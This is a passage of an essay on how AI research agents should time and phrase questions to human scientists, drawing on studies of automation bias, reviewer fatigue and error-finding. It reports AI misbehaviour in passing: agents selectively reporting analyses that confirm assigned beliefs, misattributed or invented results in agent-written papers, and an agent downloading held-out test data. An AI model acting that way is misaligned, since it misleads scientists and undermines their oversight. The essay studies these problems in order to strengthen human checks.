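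One remedy is to train the agent with several simulated people who vary in how much they talk and whether they volunteer information, then test it with a kind of person it hasn't met. Li and colleagues took a small step in this direction when they replaced GPT-4o, their simulated user, with a much smaller open model, and their main result held. But both simulators were cooperative and answered accurately, so this doesn't show how the agent would do with a real technician. A laboratory could also let the agent ask a few open questions at set points, such as after each batch, even if they don't target a known gap.

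### When a tired reviewer trains the agent

Some systems, such as SmartPause, keep adjusting their threshold for asking after training, based on what people approve. But people may approve something without looking at it.

Suppose 20% of the enzyme agent's data-cleaning decisions are wrong. An alert technician who catches 90% of the mistakes approves 82% of the requests. After a busy month, the technician starts approving everything. The perfect record counts as evidence that the stage is safe, so the software lowers the threshold and the agent asks less. The agent is wrong as often as before, but fewer of its mistakes reach a person, and the software doesn't raise the threshold again because the technician keeps approving every request.

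Reviewers seem to drift toward approval. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more approving. Keeping the threshold high doesn't fully solve the problem, because more requests may tire the reviewer further. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that, for this reason, the safest system doesn't ask about everything.

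A better remedy is to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes before learning from their approvals. The laboratory could mix a few requests with known mistakes into the real ones, and tell reviewers that it does this. If the technician catches 90% of them, an approval lowers the chance of a mistake from 20% to about 2%. If the technician catches only 20%, an approval lowers the chance only to about 17%, and the software should hardly change the threshold. The software could also learn from later outcomes, such as repeat measurements on a random sample of approved decisions, which don't depend on how carefully anyone read the request.

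*Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests flagging low-quality approvals. These proposals are all untested for research agents. Until they are tested, a laboratory can give each stage a minimum threshold that approvals can't lower, and keep a fixed gate before expensive steps such as the $6,000 order.

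## Can the scientist give a good answer?

An agent can ask at the right moment and still gain nothing if the scientist answers wrongly or approves without looking. In experiments, people's reliability varied a good deal with what they saw before they answered and how many requests they had already handled, although it is a fixed number in the formula for a fallible expert.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

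| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got over half of the misleading cases wrong.

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered critically evaluating AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors put the right diagnosis first 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the others. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without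 planted errors, the doctors given flawed advice got only about 62% right on the other three.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies of automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did something close to their real jobs. A technician who has to deal with a spoiled experiment may be more careful than someone paid to rate examples.

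However, answers in research are often hard to check, which seems to make people defer more to an AI's suggestions. If an agent asks "Was it the sensor?", a scientist can say yes in a second, but checking may take an hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra effort.

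### What frequent questions do to people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test of attention. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one routine permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing permission requests with an automatic check. Even so, the decline suggests that people pay less attention as requests accumulate.

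In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. This suggests that people can push back on an agent when they have something substantial to consider, though plans may also be wrong more often.

The effect of interruptions on people's other work is less clear. Anthropic says business users who switched to the automatic check complete about 25% more code changes. Those users chose to switch, so they may have been more productive anyway. Nobody seems to have measured how long a scientist takes to get back to a half-finished experiment after an agent's question.

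### Can experts find the mistakes?

When the agent asks for a check, the scientist has to find errors in someone else's work, often with little time. Queen and colleagues tested this by planting errors in a paper written from one of DiscoveryAgent's projects and giving eight reviewers an hour each to review it. Four had the paper and the code. The other four could also question an audit agent, an AI system with access to the project's complete record.

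| | Paper and code | With the audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four people without the audit agent made only one report that matched a planted error, so three of them found none or almost none. Some of their other reports may have described real problems that nobody had planted. Eight people is a tiny sample, but the gap between the groups is large.

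More time and better records help scientists give good answers. In *FARS* (2026), 55 volunteer reviewers examined 140 machine learning papers that an automated system had written, with access to the code, logs and raw results. They flagged integrity problems, such as invented results or methods that didn't match the code, in 39 of the papers (28%). Nobody knows how many problems they missed. The reviewers often disagreed about quality. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, only 28% received identical ratings, although another 47% received ratings one level apart.

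Some problems don't show up in any single analysis. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same data and question but opposite prior beliefs, for example that immigration strengthens or weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one. The agents tended to confirm the beliefs they were given. Three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics judged summaries of 40 of these analyses, and at least two of the three found no major error in 31.

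The reviewers may well have been right about each analysis, but they couldn't see that the agent had picked it from a hundred analyses. Their agreement with each other was also low, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Human authors and reviewers miss many mistakes too. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that researchers confirmed 263 of the possible mistakes an AI checker had flagged in 60 published AI papers. A laboratory could therefore run such a checker before asking a person, but it would still need the person. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all cases where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also take up a scientist's time.

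### The case for fewer questions

In a laboratory where machines work all night, people can easily become the slowest part. Ochiai, Tahara-Arai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automating care by self-maintainability for full laboratory automation* that people still schedule the equipment, restock it and deal with errors, which limits how many experiments can run at once. Scientific judgement is also slow. The Liverpool chemists spent about 35 person-hours choosing ten batches. The system in *FARS* finished 166 papers, one every two and a half hours, and the reviewers did not get to 26 of them in about three weeks of work.

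Checking already takes up much of the time that AI saves. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, gives more of the results:

- 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years
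- 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses
- of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter

For somebody who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. Answering ten 15-minute questions a week would take another two and a half hours, and together these would use up more than half of the saving. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, and they estimated their own savings. But the survey shows that scientists would have to fit an agent's questions into time that is already short.

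### Why skipping the check may not save time

The usual reply is that somebody has to check eventually, and checking gets more expensive the longer it waits. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu calls the time spent on checking a "verification tax". Gamble notes that in physical fields, checking a prediction means running the experiment. If the lead scientist could see in 15 minutes that three of the twelve enzyme variants would never fold properly, asking would save $1,500 and three places on the robot. Otherwise, the laboratory would learn this only after paying for the three variants.

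The reviews of the automated papers support the same conclusion. Only 16 of the 140 papers reached the usual standard for acceptance at a leading conference, and 14 of those had just one reviewer. Reviewers complained most often about the experiments, especially too few datasets and poor evidence that the results would hold elsewhere. A person could have raised both problems at the planning stage, before the system spent an average of $1,120 on each paper. This might have helped, but that is only a guess because nobody ran the system with a stop at that stage.

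*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a proposed research agenda, objects to calling people a bottleneck because people who only review finished work lose the chance to guide it, and one early error can invalidate a whole branch of a project. This seems right for questions about direction, but it doesn't justify dozens of permission requests a day, which a spending limit or an automatic check could handle. The survey is therefore better evidence for asking fewer and better questions than for asking none.

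### What a useful question contains

Here is a poor question from the enzyme project:

> Some readings in the archive look wrong, probably because of a faulty sensor. Remove them and continue?

It doesn't identify the readings or mention any other explanation, and "yes" is the easiest reply. Here is a better one, for the technician:

> Did anything change at the instrument, or in how you prepared the samples, in the week of 9 March? Could you answer this before reading on? Forty melting temperatures from that week are about four degrees high. Should the prediction model leave them out, correct them or use them as they are? A faulty sensor could explain them, since all forty came from instrument B and instrument A read normally. A different buffer could too, since the buffer field is blank for 31 of them. I have found no evidence so far for a real effect, and the samples include nine unrelated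 variants. The readings are attached, but the log for instrument B has no entries for that week. Fitting the model without the forty readings changes five of the twelve variants it recommends. Remeasuring ten samples would take the robot six hours. The $6,000 order depends on your answer, and "I don't know" is a useful one. If there is no reply by noon on Thursday, the order will wait and the robot will run the calcium tests instead.

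This message contains the decision, the evidence for each option, what the agent has tried, what depends on the answer, and what happens if nobody replies. It takes a minute or two to read, which is reasonable for a $6,000 decision but far too long for a $20 order.

In its message, the agent asks what the technician remembers before it mentions the sensor. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on a wrong suggestion if they decide before they see it. The same paper reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone, but can increase it otherwise. Attaching the forty readings is therefore more useful than adding a fluent paragraph about why sensors drift.

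The agent should link each result in its question to the run that produced it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) found that when research agents reported unsupported numbers, the numbers usually existed in their files but belonged to something else. A test of whether a number appeared anywhere in the files accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. The agent should also state how many analyses it tried and what it left out, because a reviewer can't see either from the result alone.

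Whether to include the agent's confidence is less obvious. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 doctors. Half saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a red, amber or green rating for its advice on each case, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The ratings were averages from three companies' models or model families, so they could flag cases where ChatGPT was confidently wrong, which a model's own confidence might not do. The enzyme agent could get a rating from other models and show it after the technician has answered the first question.

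### Whom to ask, and when

If the technician is on holiday, the lead scientist may offer a theory about the high readings, but the agent already has a theory and would do better to remeasure some samples or wait for the technician. Experience helps more with questions of judgement, as the mammogram study suggests.

Grouping questions reduces interruptions. Suppose the technician needs five minutes to answer each question and ten minutes to get back to work after each interruption. Six questions take 90 minutes if sent separately and 40 if sent in one message. The agent shouldn't hold back a question that affects everything else, such as what "more heat-tolerant" means, to fill a message. It also shouldn't send a list of thirty, since the later answers would probably be worse. A sensible habit is to send each person one short list before they go home, with the most important question first.

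If the scientist won't answer until morning, the agent can pause, as it should for the $6,000 order, or do reversible work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also pursue both possibilities, for example by having the robot test a spare sample with and without calcium. This would use up some enzyme, but the results might make the question unnecessary.

Keeping options open depends on being able to return to an earlier stage of the work. DiscoveryAgent saves its state and code throughout a project. When an audit showed that it had downloaded data meant for the final test, Queen and colleagues resumed from the last clean round with tighter controls. A laboratory can also restart an analysis from an earlier step, but it can't restore a sample it has used.

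Sometimes waiting causes a loss that can't be undone, such as when a sample will spoil overnight. The scientist should decide in advance what the agent may do in such cases. Ochiai and colleagues describe a robot that drops one of several plates. The system asks whether to cancel, which discards the remaining samples, or continue, which skips the steps for the lost plate. If nobody is likely to answer at three in the morning, the scientist could choose one of these as the default before leaving. The agent should never treat silence as approval for something like the order.

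### When they disagree

Suppose the technician says the sensor was fine, but the agent still thinks it was faulty. If the reply doesn't address the evidence, the agent should briefly restate it once and ask about the specific conflict: "Instrument A read normally that week. Could anything else explain that?" After that, it should raise the matter again only if it learns something new, because the technician may give in just from being tired of arguing.

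The agent should also be willing to change its mind when a reviewer offers good evidence, but not just because the reviewer is irritated. In one of Queen and colleagues' sessions, a reviewer challenged an error that the audit agent had reported, pointing to evidence in a figure. The audit agent recognised that the two numbers measured different things and withdrew the claim.

Consulting a second expert is worth the time if a mistake would be expensive and the dispute is about facts or methods. The second expert should see the evidence before hearing what the agent or the first expert concluded, or their opinion won't be independent. The low agreement among reviewers suggests that second opinions will often differ, but it is better to discover a disagreement before placing the order. If the experts remain divided, another measurement may help more than a third opinion.

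When the disagreement is about priorities, or there is no time to settle it, the agent should follow the scientist's decision and record its objection with the evidence. If the twelve variants later fail, the scientist can use that record to see where to look first.

The final decision should stay with the responsible scientist, even though the agent will sometimes be right. The scientist answers for the money, the safety of the work and the published claim, and may know things that aren't in the agent's files. Letting whoever argues more persuasively decide would also be a poor rule, because people defer to fluent machines.

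An agent's reports are still worth checking. Ai2 describes a researcher who used an AI system to test algorithms from his own published papers. The system reported an error in one of them. He investigated, concluded that the system was right and asked the journal to retract the paper.

### Will scientists still know how to answer?

If the agent handles everything routine, the scientist sees only the hard cases. People are most likely to get these wrong, and answering them takes a sense of what ordinary data look like. A technician who hasn't seen a normal melting curve for a year may not recognise a strange one, and future technicians may never have learned what a normal one looks like.

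Scientists could lose skills by relying on AI, but there is little direct evidence of this so far. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees may lose the ability to reason independently, but it relies largely on opinion papers and surveys. *Trusting the Tool* cites a more direct result from office work, where people who received fluent AI help felt that they understood a lot but learned the least. A loss of skill would matter because, in the mammogram study, the most experienced radiologists were the best at resisting wrong suggestions. If scientists lose practice, they will catch fewer of the agent's mistakes, and asking them will be less useful.

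The simplest remedy is to keep some routine work for people. The random checks proposed earlier for measuring confident errors could also give the technician practice, if the technician works out an answer before seeing the agent's. Students could clean a small dataset by hand and then compare their choices with the agent's. This work takes time the agent was supposed to save, so laboratories will be tempted to drop it when they get busy, which is also when their people are most likely to approve things without reading them.
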